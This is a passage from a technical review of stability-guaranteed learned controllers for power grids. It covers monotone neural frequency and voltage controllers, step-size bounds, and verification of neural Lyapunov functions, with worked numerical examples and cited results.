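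For comparison, they trained an ordinary neural network without the monotone structure on the same task. Its training loss also settled at a low value, though not as low as the monotone network's. When they ran it as a controller, the frequencies and angles oscillated widely and the grid was unstable, whereas the monotone controller brought the grid back to equilibrium.

Cui and colleagues blame the failure on the limited number of training samples, but the short training window may also have contributed, since a slowly growing oscillation can look harmless for two seconds. They show only one unconstrained controller and do not report how often such training fails, so the experiment shows that a controller with a low loss can be unstable, but not that this usually happens. According to *Stability-constrained Learning*, a project page from a UC San Diego research group in this field, operators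 would rather keep proven linear controllers than accept learned ones without guarantees.

The monotone controller also outperformed linear droop control with coefficients optimised for the same objective. Its average loss over random starting states with frequency deviations of up to 0.15 Hz was 11.4% lower. In a separate test, the load at one bus rose by 0.05 p.u. for five seconds. The maximum frequency deviation was similar under both controllers, but the monotone controller used much less control power.

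Training the monotone network with a standard policy-gradient algorithm instead of through the model raised its loss by about 5% and its training time from 1,080 to 4,206 seconds. The policy-gradient algorithm estimates the effect of each weight from sampled outcomes.

The proof uses the second-order swing equation, but the tests used the sixth-order model. In the swing equation, the controller responds instantly to the true frequency, so the theorem allows arbitrarily steep slopes. With a measurement delay, a steep controller can become unstable. The successful tests suggest that the learned slopes were moderate enough for this model, but a different grid or slower measurements would need new tests.

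### Returning to the nominal frequency

A monotone controller acts only while the frequency differs from its nominal value, so a lasting imbalance leaves a permanent deviation. Suppose an imbalance of 1 unit of power would shift a grid's frequency by 1 Hz without control. If a droop controller adds 3 units per hertz of deviation, a shortfall of 0.8 units makes the frequency settle 0.2 Hz below nominal. Secondary control normally restores the nominal frequency.

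Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems*, give this task to the learned controller. They build on proportional-integral (PI) control, which responds to the present error and also to the sum of all past errors. In the notation of the swing equation, their controller is

u = g(ω) + r(s), with ds/dt = ω.

The variable s accumulates the frequency deviation ω over time. While the frequency is too low, s falls and the controller adds more power. s stops changing only when ω is zero. Here g and r are monotone neural networks of the kind described above, rather than the straight lines used in conventional PI controllers.

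The stability proof extends the earlier one. For an isolated grid with one frequency and a power surplus p, the equilibrium has ω = 0 and r(s*) = p. Let R be the integral of r, and define

V = ½Mω² + R(s) − R(s*) − r(s*)(s − s*).

The terms in s measure how far R lies above its tangent line at s*. Because r increases, R curves upward and never drops below that line. When we differentiate V, the terms that contain r(s) cancel, and the result is again

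dV/dt = −Dω² − ωg(ω).

The integral part stores and releases energy without creating any, so it can restore the frequency without undermining stability.

For a network, the paper replaces the swing equation with a more general property called equilibrium-independent passivity. Roughly, each node can release no more energy than it has received, whichever equilibrium serves as the reference. The proof applies to any node with this property, including the vehicles in a platoon, and does not depend on the exact parameters. It requires each line's power flow to increase with the angle difference. The sine function does so only up to 90 degrees, so the paper extends the flow beyond that range as a straight line. Because real lines do not behave that way, the result holds on an actual grid only for starting states whose trajectories stay within 90 degrees.

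The integral part is also more sensitive to power limits than the plain monotone controller. The theorem assumes that an equilibrium at the nominal frequency exists, but there is none if, for example, the shortfall is 0.8 and the inverters can supply only 0.5. The variable s then keeps falling. When the lost generation returns, the controller continues to inject power until s recovers, which can push the frequency above nominal. Small measurement errors can also prevent the integrals from settling. If two buses' frequency meters disagree by a constant amount, no common frequency stops both integrals, and the two controllers' outputs drift apart.

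Cui, Jiang and colleagues report costs during the transient at least 30% lower than with optimised linear controllers on vehicle platoons and power networks. Neural controllers without the monotone structure often became unstable. A follow-up paper, *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), treats systems with several inputs and outputs, where the controller maps one vector to another. "Increasing" then means that the change in output and the change in input never point in opposing directions. The controller uses gradients of strictly convex neural networks, which have this property, and the same convex networks form part of the Lyapunov function.

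If each bus has its own integral term and the buses don't communicate, the frequency returns to nominal, but the split of the work between generators may be expensive. The split is cheapest when all generators have the same marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of power. For example, two generators with costs ½u² and ½ × 3u² cover a shortfall of 0.8 most cheaply by supplying 0.6 and 0.2, which makes both marginal costs 0.6.

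In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022), neighbouring buses exchange their marginal costs. Each bus adjusts its integral according to its frequency deviation and the difference between its marginal cost and its neighbours'. The integrals can settle only when the frequency is nominal and all marginal costs are equal. Earlier controllers of this type set power in proportion to the integral. The learned version can use any increasing function of the integral, so training can improve how the system reaches the final state without changing that state. The costs must be strictly convex but need not be quadratic, and the marginal-cost curves of different buses may differ only by a scaling factor.

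### Adding frequency limits

None of these controllers keeps the frequency within a band on the way to equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Transient Frequency Control with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yuan, Zhao and Cortés, 2022) adds that property by combining a Lyapunov function with a barrier-type condition. The condition comes from a controller without learning in *Distributed Transient Frequency Control for Power Networks with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (Zhang and Cortés, 2018).

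Each bus has a lower limit ω_min and, closer to nominal, a threshold ω_th at which the controller starts to act. Below the threshold, the controller has to ensure that

M dω/dt ≥ −α(ω − ω_min) / (ω_th − ω),

where α is increasing and α(0) = 0. With a limit of −0.2, a threshold of −0.1 and α(s) = 2s, the right-hand side is −2 at a deviation of −0.15, about −0.22 at −0.19, and zero at the limit. The frequency can therefore approach the limit but not cross it. Just below the threshold, the denominator is close to zero and the condition permits almost any rate of fall, so the controller can start from zero output without a jump. A matching condition protects the upper limit.

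To enforce the condition, the controller at a bus needs data on the power on the bus's lines and the bus's own uncontrolled injection, because together they determine how fast the frequency is changing. The plain monotone controller needs only the local frequency.

Stability requires the total energy V to fall, but not every bus has to contribute at every moment. Let ω∞ be the deviation at which the grid would settle without control. Yuan, Zhao and Cortés allow the controller at bus i to add energy at a rate of up to

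D̃ᵢ(ωᵢ − ω∞)² + bᵢ,

where D̃ᵢ is smaller than the bus's natural damping Dᵢ and the budgets bᵢ of all buses add up to zero. A bus with a positive budget may temporarily add more energy than its own damping removes, while a bus with a negative budget has to make up for it. This condition allows more controllers than monotonicity does, so training has more options.

Neighbouring buses can set their budgets without a central coordinator. Each bus has a number ξᵢ, learned during training, and its budget is the sum of the differences between its own number and those of its neighbours. If two connected buses have the numbers 0.3 and 0.1, the difference adds 0.2 to the first bus's budget and subtracts 0.2 from the second's, so the budgets always sum to zero over the whole grid. Only buses whose frequencies are beyond their thresholds take part, so the budgets disappear once the disturbance has passed.

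The resulting theorem guarantees that, from a suitable level set of V, the grid returns to equilibrium and any bus whose frequency starts within its limits stays within them. The theorem assumes that ω∞ lies between the two thresholds, where the controller does nothing. If losing a generator would leave the uncontrolled grid 0.3 Hz low and the thresholds are at 0.1 Hz, the guarantee does not apply. Yuan, Zhao and Cortés also place no limit on the controller's power, since they assume no bound on the size of the disturbance. The combined guarantee therefore depends on sufficient reserves, as the barrier filter's does, while the monotone controller's guarantee of stability alone does not.

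Three controllers were compared on the 39-bus system, with a frequency band of 59.8 to 60.2 Hz. For two seconds, the uncontrolled power injection at bus 38 changed by up to 100% of its nominal value. The cost function combines frequency deviation and control effort.

| Controller | Stable | Within the band | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned monotone controller | Yes | No | 1.155 |
| Earlier controller without learning | Yes | Yes | 2.165 |
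| Learned controller with budgets | Yes | Yes | 1.044 |

The monotone controller restored equilibrium but left the band, as its theorem allows. The controller with budgets, which adds the frequency limits, had a control cost about 10% lower than the monotone controller's and less than half that of the earlier controller that respected the band. Yuan, Zhao and Cortés attribute the lower cost to more buses sharing the work of containing a disturbance. Their evidence comes from a single type of disturbance, and they leave more detailed models of generators and inverters to future work.

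When the measured frequency had random errors of up to 0.05 Hz, the lowest frequency fell slightly below the band, violating the frequency limit. Adding a training penalty on abrupt changes in the control signal reduced the fluctuations but did not prevent the violation. The theorem does not give the safety margin needed to prevent it.

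## Voltage controllers whose structure makes them stable

Monotone controllers can also stabilise voltage, but monotonicity alone is not enough. In the swing equation, a generator's inertia prevents the frequency from jumping, and the proof of frequency stability assumes that the controller reacts continuously. In the linear model of a distribution grid, voltage has no inertia and changes as soon as an inverter changes its reactive power. The inverter measures and acts only at intervals, so if a correction is too strong, the voltage overshoots before the next measurement, and the next correction may overshoot even further. A proof of voltage stability therefore also needs an upper limit on the controller's slope or on the size of its steps.

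### Overshoot at a single bus

Several learned controllers use the update rule

q(t+1) = q(t) + ε(φ(v(t)) − q(t)).

The learned function φ maps the measured voltage to a reactive power target that decreases as voltage rises. The step size ε, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance to the target that the inverter covers in one update.

For a single bus with X = 0.5, v̂ = 1.06 p.u. and the target φ(v) = −10(v − 1), the equilibrium is 1.01 p.u., where the inverter absorbs 0.1 p.u. With ε = 0.4 and the inverter starting at zero, the voltage starts at 1.06 p.u. The first update takes it to 0.94 p.u. and the second to 1.108 p.u. Each deviation from equilibrium is 1.4 times as large as the last and has the opposite sign. A real inverter's power limit would stop the growth but not the oscillation.

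If e is the distance from the equilibrium voltage, each update gives

e(t+1) = (1 − ε − 0.5 × 10ε)e(t) = (1 − 6ε)e(t).

The error therefore shrinks only if ε is below 1/3. With ε = 1/6, a single update removes it. If the inverter adjusted its output continuously, the error would shrink to zero no matter how steep the slope was.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022) note in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* that droop control, a conventional method adopted in the inverter standard IEEE 1547, can also be unstable if its gains are badly chosen. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025) presents a method for designing conventional Volt/Var rules with guaranteed stability.

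### A bound on the step size

The 2025 paper by Yuan, Feng and colleagues proves a general limit on ε. Its Lyapunov function is the squared voltage error, weighted by the inverse of X:

D = (v − v*)ᵀ X⁻¹ (v − v*)

Let e = v − v* be the voltage error and δ = φ(v) − φ(v*) the difference between the present target and the equilibrium target. In the linear model, one update gives

e(t+1) = (1 − ε)e + εXδ.

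Substituting this into D gives

D(t+1) = (1 − ε)² eᵀX⁻¹e + 2ε(1 − ε) δᵀe + ε² δᵀXδ.

The weight X⁻¹ cancels the X in the middle term and leaves δᵀe, which is never positive for a monotonically decreasing controller. The proof drops this term. The last term represents overshoot. Let L be the controller's largest slope, so that the length of δ is at most L times the length of e, and let ‖X‖ be the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. The last term is then at most ε²L²‖X‖²D(t), so

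D(t+1) ≤ [(1 − ε)² + ε²L²‖X‖²] D(t).

The factor in square brackets is below 1 if

ε < 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²).

With such a step and ε no greater than 1, D falls at every update and the voltages approach their equilibrium from any starting point. There is only one equilibrium, because if there were two, the grid equation would require reactive power to rise with voltage between them, which the controller does not allow.

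In the one-bus example, L‖X‖ is 5, so the theorem guarantees stability for steps below 2/26, or 0.077. Steps between 0.077 and 0.333 are also stable, but the theorem does not cover them, so a designer who relies on it cannot use the ideal step of 0.167. At 0.077, each update leaves 54% of the error, and it takes eight updates to bring the error below 1%.

The slowdown grows with the slope. At a slope of 40, the exact limit on the step is 0.095, but the theorem allows only 0.005. At that step, the same reduction takes 42 updates. With X = 0.05 and a slope of 10, however, the theorem allows any step below 1.

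The theorem is this cautious because it drops the middle term, which contains the controller's useful work. For controllers that use only their own bus's voltage, the same Lyapunov function gives a better result if the proof keeps this term. In that case δ = −Me, where M is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and L. Measured by D, an update then multiplies the error by a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 1 − ε(1 + L‖X‖) and 1 − ε. D therefore falls whenever

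ε < 2/(1 + L‖X‖),

which is exactly 0.333 in the example.

In *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022) cite this larger limit only for starting points close to the equilibrium. For arbitrary starting points, they prove stability when ε is below 2/(1 + L‖X‖)², or 0.056 in the example. Their proof measures the error without the weight X⁻¹, which overstates the overshoot.

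### Learning with only local measurements

The first controllers in this line of work had no step-size limit because their theory assumed continuous adjustment. In *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021) let each controller set the rate at which its inverter's reactive power changes:

dqᵢ/dt = gᵢ(vᵢ)

The function gᵢ is zero while the voltage is within its limits and strictly decreasing outside them. The Lyapunov function is V = ½gᵀXg, where g collects the outputs of all controllers. Since dv/dt = Xg, its derivative is

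dV/dt = (Xg)ᵀ (∂g/∂v) (Xg).

Each controller reacts only to its own voltage, so ∂g/∂v is a diagonal matrix of nonpositive slopes. V therefore cannot rise, and it stops falling only when every voltage is within its limits. As with the frequency controllers, the condition contains no grid parameters.

Shi, Qu and colleagues call this property voltage stability, meaning that voltages approach the permitted band from any starting point, but with no time limit for reaching it. It also requires unlimited reactive power, because the controller keeps adjusting until the violation disappears. *Fixed-Time Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks with Impedance Awareness* (2026) addresses the lack of a time limit with a control algorithm whose gains have analytical bounds.

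Shi, Qu and colleagues built the monotone condition into a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), using the same kind of monotone network as the frequency controllers. They tested it on a simulated 56-bus grid from Southern California Edison with five controlled solar generators. In 500 scenarios that began with voltages outside the limits, the monotone policy restored them in 32 steps on average, compared with 48 for a linear controller, and used a third less reactive power.

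Ordinary DDPG ended with voltages still outside the limits in 30–40% of the test scenarios. It averaged 43 steps, fewer than the linear controller, but the simulation stopped each run after 100 steps, so failures to recover were included in the average as slow recoveries. Unlike ordinary DDPG, the linear controller is proven to be stable.

Feng and colleagues extended the theory to discrete updates. If ΔT is the time between updates and u is the vector of rates of change that the controllers request, their condition is

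−(2/ΔT) X⁻¹ ≺ ∂u/∂v ≺ 0.

A ≺ B means that the matrix B − A is positive definite. The right-hand side requires the controllers to be monotone, and the left-hand side limits how steep they can be. For one bus with X = 0.5, the slope must be below 4/ΔT. This limit is 4,000 with an update every millisecond, 4 with an update every second, and 0.67 with an update every six seconds, the interval Shi, Qu and colleagues used in a test with recorded solar and load data.

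Feng and colleagues argue that the steepness limit is normally met because inverters usually sample thousands of times a second, so their network enforces only monotonicity. However, their simulations used one-second updates, and they had to check the limit separately for the trained policies. They claim that the method guarantees stability during learning as well as deployment. With slow updates, that guarantee would require every policy produced during training to meet the limit too, which the network's structure does not ensure.

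Feng and colleagues tested the monotone policies on standard feeders with 13 and 123 buses, in simulations that used the full power-flow equations. The tests included three-phase grids, with a separate monotone controller for each phase. The policies stabilised the voltages in every scenario. Feng and colleagues report that the policies reduced transient control cost by more than 26.7% and recovery time by 23.6% on average compared with a linear policy.

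### Building the slope limit into the network

In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2021) enforce both conditions in the network itself. Each controller subtracts uᵢ(vᵢ) from its reactive power at every update, and its slope must stay between 0 and a limit kᵢ. The grid is stable if the limits satisfy

diag(k) ≺ 2X⁻¹,

where diag(k) is the diagonal matrix of the limits. In the monotone network, the designer can cap the slope of each linear piece directly. The policy then meets the conditions throughout training as well as after it.

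The limits depend on X, which Cui, Li and Zhang assume a utility can estimate in advance from smart-meter data. If the estimate is wrong, the limits could be too loose. The simplest choice is to give every bus the same limit, 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of X. Cui, Li and Zhang instead choose the limits that maximise the weighted sum of their logarithms, which allows the networks a wider range of slopes.

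For the two-bus feeder from the first section, with X₁₁ = X₁₂ = X₂₁ = 0.04 and X₂₂ = 0.10, the largest eigenvalue is 0.12 and the uniform limit is 16.7. With equal weights, the optimised limits are 30.6 at bus 1 and 12.3 at bus 2. Compared with the uniform limit, bus 1, which is closer to the substation, may react almost twice as strongly, while bus 2 must react less strongly. A designer can give bus 2 more weight if its inverter matters more.

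On a simulated 33-bus feeder, the average cost was 0.44 for the best linear controllers, 0.38 for neural networks with the uniform limit and 0.36 for neural networks with optimised limits. Optimising the limits reduced the cost by about 5% compared with the uniform limit and 18% compared with linear control. Cui, Li and Zhang do not report repeated training runs, so chance may account for part of the 5%. A network trained without the slope conditions produced large voltage oscillations.

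Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues use a small step size ε instead of a tight slope limit, so much steeper functions are safe. If an inverter jumps straight to its target, their proof requires L‖X‖ < 0.41, which means a slope below 0.83 for a bus with X = 0.5.

The proof by Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues also covers kinks in the controller and limits on each inverter's output, two practical features that the earlier stability theorems omit. Monotone ReLU networks have kinks where one linear piece meets the next. The theorems of Shi, Qu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues require a continuously differentiable controller, but Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues require only a finite slope. Limiting the output keeps a monotone function of one voltage monotone, as it did for frequency.

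Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues train their controllers to imitate the solutions of an optimiser that uses data from the whole grid. These solutions always keep voltages within the limits, so they include no examples of how to respond to a violation. The researchers therefore add artificial training examples in which an inverter uses its full capacity whenever its voltage is outside the limits. The stability proof does not depend on these examples, but without them the voltage might settle outside the limits while the inverter still has unused capacity.

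### Controllers that share measurements

If some buses can exchange measurements, a controller can respond to other voltages as well as its own. Yuan, Feng and colleagues therefore require the controllers to be monotone only collectively. For any two sets of voltages v and v′,

Σᵢ (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′))(vᵢ − v′ᵢ) ≤ 0.

The term for one bus may be positive if the terms for other buses offset it, much like the energy budgets in the frequency controller of Yuan, Zhao and Cortés. A controller that reacts only to its own bus can meet the condition by being monotone, so the earlier local controllers are a special case.

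To satisfy the condition by construction, the designer first divides the buses into groups whose members can all communicate with one another. A bus may belong to several groups. Each group has a neural network gₗ that is a convex function of its members' voltages, and the controllers are

φᵢ(v) = −Σₗ ∂gₗ/∂vᵢ.

The gradient of a convex network is monotone in the sense used for the PI controllers with several inputs, so its negative always meets the collective condition. The same design works with no communication, when each bus is its own group, and with full communication, when all buses form one group.

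The collective condition also explains why the 2025 theorem requires a smaller step than purely local controllers need. In an example with two separate buses, each with X = 0.5, the controller at bus 1 raises its target by 10 times the voltage error at bus 2, and the controller at bus 2 lowers its target by 10 times the error at bus 1. Their terms in the collective condition cancel, so the theorem applies. The exact step limit for this pair is 0.077, the same as the theorem's, so no theorem that covers all collectively monotone controllers and uses only L and ‖X‖ could allow a larger step. Controllers built from convex networks cannot behave like this pair, and the larger limit 2/(1 + L‖X‖) applies to them as well as to purely local controllers.

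Yuan, Feng and colleagues clip the network's outputs because an inverter cannot exceed its reactive power limits, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their proof does not cover clipping. For controllers that share measurements, clipping can break the collective condition, because a bus at its limit can no longer compensate for another.

For example, let the lines of a two-bus feeder have reactances of 0.2 and 0.3, so that X₁₁ = X₁₂ = X₂₁ = 0.2 and X₂₂ = 0.5. If x₁ and x₂ are the voltage deviations from nominal, the targets

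φ₁ = −4x₁ + 10x₂ and φ₂ = 10x₁ − 30x₂

are collectively monotone. Suppose bus 1 injects an extra 0.1 p.u. of reactive power. Both voltages rise by 0.02 p.u., which raises bus 1's own target by 0.12. Normally, bus 2's target falls by 0.4 in response, which brings the voltages back down. But if bus 2 is already at its limit, nothing counters the rise, and bus 1 keeps increasing its output until it reaches its own limit.

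Yuan, Feng and colleagues clip the outputs in their simulations and report no such runaway. A complete proof for shared measurements would still have to include the clipping, especially since inverters are most likely to reach their limits during severe voltage problems.

### The San Diego microgrid test

Yuan, Feng and colleagues tested the controllers in simulation on a model of the campus microgrid at the University of California, San Diego. The model has 49 buses, and inverters at 13 solar sites control reactive power. They used load and solar data from the campus from February 2020 and scaled up the solar output to cause voltage deviations of more than 5%. The simulator solved the full power-flow equations, whereas the proof uses the linear model.

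The controllers were trained with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. For each set of loads and solar outputs, an optimal power flow solver calculated the reactive power that minimised a combination of voltage deviations and line losses. The networks learned to reproduce these values from the voltages available to each controller. Training used the first 22 days of data, and the test used data from 29 February with 10% random variation added. At each 15-minute data point, the controllers made 30 updates with a step size of 0.1.

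| Controller | Voltage cost | Loss cost | Total cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.061 | 0.314 | 2.376 | – |
| No communication | 0.615 | 0.157 | 0.772 | 67.5% |
| Five small groups | 0.600 | 0.157 | 0.758 | 68.1% |
| Two large groups | 0.559 | 0.162 | 0.721 | 69.6% |
| Full communication | 0.533 | 0.165 | 0.699 | 70.6% |
| Optimal power flow | 0.188 | 0.267 | 0.456 | 80.8% |

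The controllers achieved most of the benefit without communicating. Full communication lowered the remaining cost by another 9% and closed about a quarter of the gap to optimal power flow. Yuan, Feng and colleagues give two reasons for the rest of the gap: the controllers do not see the voltages at buses without solar inverters, and monotonicity may prevent them from copying the best solution. The test included no network trained without the monotone condition, so it does not show how much each reason contributes.

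The test also does not show how often voltages left their band. The cost adds up squared deviations from nominal voltage, so a low total could still include a few violations, which the theorem does not rule out.

It is unclear whether the theorem covers the step size of 0.1, because Yuan, Feng and colleagues do not report L. The step meets their bound only if L‖X‖ is below 4.36. The line data in the paper put ‖X‖ at about 0.057 p.u. per megavar (MVar, a unit of reactive power) for the 13 sites, so L, the largest slope, would have to be below about 76 MVar per p.u. A generator whose output went from zero to its 5 MVar limit over a voltage change of 0.05 p.u. would exceed that, with a slope of 100. Ignoring clipping, the larger limit for convex networks would allow slopes up to about 330.

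Yuan, Feng and colleagues also added random errors to the voltage measurements. They describe 0.5% as a common precision for smart meters in the United States and 1% as the largest error allowed in power systems. With 1% noise, the total cost rose by 0.4% without communication and by 0.1% with full communication.

This agrees with a second theorem in the paper, which shows that bounded errors cause only bounded deviations from the equilibrium. Small steps also help, because they average out random errors. In the one-bus example, steps of 0.077 and 0.3 are both stable, but random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 p.u. make the voltage fluctuate by about 0.005 p.u. with the smaller step and by 0.025 p.u. with the larger one.

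Averaging doesn't remove a constant error. If the meter in the example always reads 0.01 p.u. too high, the voltage settles about 0.008 p.u. too low, whatever the step size. The microgrid test included only random errors.

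## Lyapunov functions learned from data

The stability proofs for frequency controllers start from a formula for the grid's energy, which assumes that lines lose no power. Real lines have resistance, especially in distribution grids. In *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability*, Cui and Zhang (2021) point out that no analytic energy function is known for such grids, so they train a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function. This training does not prove that the learned function meets the Lyapunov conditions everywhere, and rigorous checks of such functions have so far succeeded mainly on very small systems.

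### What resistance does to the energy function

The line terms cancel in the proof for lossless lines, but resistance adds terms that do not cancel. In Cui and Zhang's model, a line with conductance G adds G cos(θ₁ − θ₂) to the power leaving the generator at each end. These two terms have the same sign, and the energy they remove depends on the path the angles take.

Suppose G is 0.1 and the two angles start equal. If both advance by 0.2 radians, the cosine terms remove 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 units of energy. The angles then move apart by equal amounts until they differ by 60 degrees, which has no net effect. If both now move back by 0.2 radians, the terms return only 0.02 units, because cos 60° is 0.5. When the gap closes again, the angles are back where they began, but the system has lost 0.02 units of energy. The same loop in reverse adds 0.02 units. A potential energy has only one value for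 each set of angles, so it cannot account for these terms.

A standard theorem guarantees that a Lyapunov function exists near every asymptotically stable equilibrium but gives no practical formula for one, so it is reasonable to search numerically.

### The learned function as a penalty

Cui and Zhang train in two stages. In the first, every inverter follows linear droop control, and a network with 50 hidden neurons learns a function V of all angles and frequency deviations. In each of 4,000 training rounds, they draw 500 random states and use the swing equation to calculate dV/dt at each. The loss favours states where V falls, penalises states where V is lower than at the equilibrium, and keeps dV/dt near zero at the equilibrium.

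The state changes quickly far from the equilibrium, so training could lower a simple loss by making V fall very steeply there while V still rises in places closer to the equilibrium. Cui and Zhang therefore limit how much a steep fall can lower the loss, and they draw half the samples from near the equilibrium. Once most samples meet the Lyapunov conditions, Cui and Zhang reuse the samples that fail in the next round. By the end, 99.9% of samples meet the conditions.

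In the second stage V stays fixed, and the algorithm trains a monotone controller like those described earlier. At each simulated step it adds a penalty proportional to

max(0, dV/dt + β(V − V*)),

where V* is the value at the equilibrium and β is 0.005. If V is 2 above V*, it must fall by at least 0.01 per second to avoid a penalty. If it rises by 0.03 per second instead, the expression equals 0.04.

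In simulations of the 39-bus system, the controller trained with this penalty had a cost about 19% lower than optimised linear droop, and the controller trained without it had a cost about 14% lower. Cui and Zhang then started the grid away from equilibrium and disconnected two lines after six seconds. With the penalty-trained controller, the frequency deviated by about 0.1 Hz after the disconnection and settled within two seconds. The controller trained without the penalty made the grid diverge, even though its average cost in training was lower than droop's.

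Both controllers had the same monotone structure, so monotonicity alone did not stabilise this grid. The cause may be line resistance or the update interval of 0.02 seconds, which can be too long for a steep controller even without losses.

The method also ran on a modified 300-bus system with 100 generators. For the widest range of starting frequencies, its median cost was 14% lower than droop control's with the penalty and 10% lower without the penalty. Training V took 209 seconds, compared with 117 seconds for the 39-bus system. The method scales this well because it never checks the whole state space.

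### Why passing samples is not a proof

In Cui and Zhang's test, the 0.1% of samples that failed had frequency deviations close to zero, and the Lyapunov function V rose only slightly at those samples. Cui and Zhang consider this negligible when V is used as a penalty, and they leave verification over a whole region to future work.

Even if a learned function met the Lyapunov conditions at every sample, it could still violate them elsewhere. The 39-bus model has 20 dimensions, ten angles and ten frequencies. A region of violations half as wide as the sampled range in each dimension fills only about a millionth of the volume, and a million uniformly random samples would have about a 39% chance of missing it entirely. The same type of fault could still push the grid into that region every time, because real disturbances are not random draws.

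The 99.9% figure also applies to droop control. The controller affects dV/dt, and the second stage replaces the controller. As with any penalty, training can also lower control costs by allowing some violations.

Cui and Zhang also train V for one equilibrium, although the equilibrium angles shift when loads change. They accept this limitation when V is used as a training aid, but caution that a stability certificate would have to account for the shift. A filter could force V to decrease during operation, but it would need every angle and frequency in real time, and each inverter in their system measures only its own frequency.

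### Searching for counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao took a stricter approach in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). A learner proposes a control law and a Lyapunov function, and a second program, the falsifier, searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Power System Transient Stability*, adapt this method to grids. Their falsifier uses a solver called dReal to look for any state in a chosen region X, other than the equilibrium, where

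V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0.

If the solver finds a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions, the program adds that state and some random states near it to the training set, and training resumes. This repeats until the solver proves that no such state exists.

The solver divides the region into boxes and calculates bounds that hold throughout each box, instead of sampling points. Suppose dV/dt = x − x² for x between 1.2 and 2. Over the whole interval, x is at most 2 and x² is at least 1.44, so dV/dt is at most 0.56. This bound is inconclusive, so the solver splits the interval. Between 1.6 and 2, the bound is 2 − 2.56 = −0.56, which rules out a counterexample. The remaining pieces, from 1.2 to 1.4 and from 1.4 to 1.6, have bounds of −0.04 and −0.36, which completes the proof. With n state variables, halving a box in every dimension produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes, so the work can grow quickly.

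The solver allows a small numerical tolerance, which is 0.01 in the final check by Zhao and colleagues. When it finds no counterexample, that result is reliable, but a counterexample it reports may only come within the tolerance of violating the conditions. Close to the equilibrium, V and dV/dt both approach zero, so the bounds cannot distinguish a slight fall in V from a slight rise. Such checks therefore normally leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which needs a separate argument. The formula in the paper excludes only the equilibrium point.

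A successful search certifies the Lyapunov conditions throughout X, but the guaranteed region of attraction is only a level set of V inside X, as with the energy function.

The certificate also applies only to the equations the solver receives. The solver needs an explicit model to bound dV/dt, although Zhao and colleagues call their method model-free. In their 39-bus test, the model is a swing equation with constant voltages and no line resistance, which already has an analytic Lyapunov function. The learned function gave a larger estimated region of attraction than two existing methods, but the test did not cover lossy lines. A test on a 13-bus microgrid included substantial resistance, but only one of the five inverters had a learned law.

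Zhao and colleagues report learning times of 12.5 seconds for a single machine, 1,264 seconds for the 39-bus system and 2,764 seconds for a 123-bus feeder. The number of buses is a poor measure of difficulty in these tests. The feeder test had only two generators and two microgrids to stabilise after a third microgrid disconnected, while the 39-bus test had nine controlled generators, with 18 angles and frequencies in total.

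Later results make the 39-bus solving time hard to explain. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports that a tool based on dReal had not verified a learned function for a two-generator system with four state variables after seven days. Differences in the networks and regions can greatly change solving times. But Zhao and colleagues show V for one generator at a time and do not explain how the solver handled all 18 variables together, so their 39-bus certificate needs independent confirmation.

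### The largest certified systems

*Safe Domains of Attraction* verified its two-generator function with another program, α,β-CROWN, which is built to calculate bounds on neural networks. In *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026) replace the solver with a mesh of test points. They study railway substations whose converters jointly feed a resistive overhead line. The converters use conventional droop control, and the neural network represents only V.

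At every mesh point, their method requires

dV/dt < −L_V(1 + L_f)h,

where h is the largest distance from any state to its nearest mesh point. L_V and L_f are meant to limit how fast V and the right-hand side of the system's equations can change between points. If dV/dt can rise by at most 0.3 per unit of distance and h is 0.1, a value of −0.04 at each mesh point keeps dV/dt negative in between.

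| Substations | Solver: time | Mesh: time | Solver: region of attraction | Mesh: region of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 s | 22 s | 41% | 51% |
| 4 | 3,664 s | 295 s | 46% | 53% |
| 5 | No result after 48,600 s | 2,361 s | – | 63% |

The mesh is much faster, but it still took eight times as long with five substations as with four. At that rate, ten substations would take about two and a half years.

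Liu and colleagues also use estimates where a proof needs upper bounds. They calculate L_f at the equilibrium and take L_V from the steepest slope found at the mesh points. For example, if a line's flow is sin θ and the equilibrium is at 60 degrees, the slope is 0.5 there but 1 at zero degrees, so the estimate would be half the true maximum. Their formula leaves out the curvature of V, which affects how fast dV/dt changes. The condition also cannot hold right next to the equilibrium, where dV/dt approaches zero.

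The mesh result is therefore strong numerical evidence but not a proof. Liu and colleagues also ran six fault tests with physical controller boards connected to a real-time emulation of the railway. The system recovered every time, which is consistent with the estimated regions, but the tests cover only six trajectories.

A valid certificate can also cover only a small share of states. For a single inverter, *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026) reports a neural certificate that covers 13.8% of the examined states, compared with 2.23% for a classical method. Adding fewer than 50 detailed simulations and a statistical model makes the region more than 3.2 times as large, but the guarantee for the added part is only probabilistic.

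Another way to reduce the work is to certify a network in parts. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each unit i its own function Vᵢ, which must satisfy

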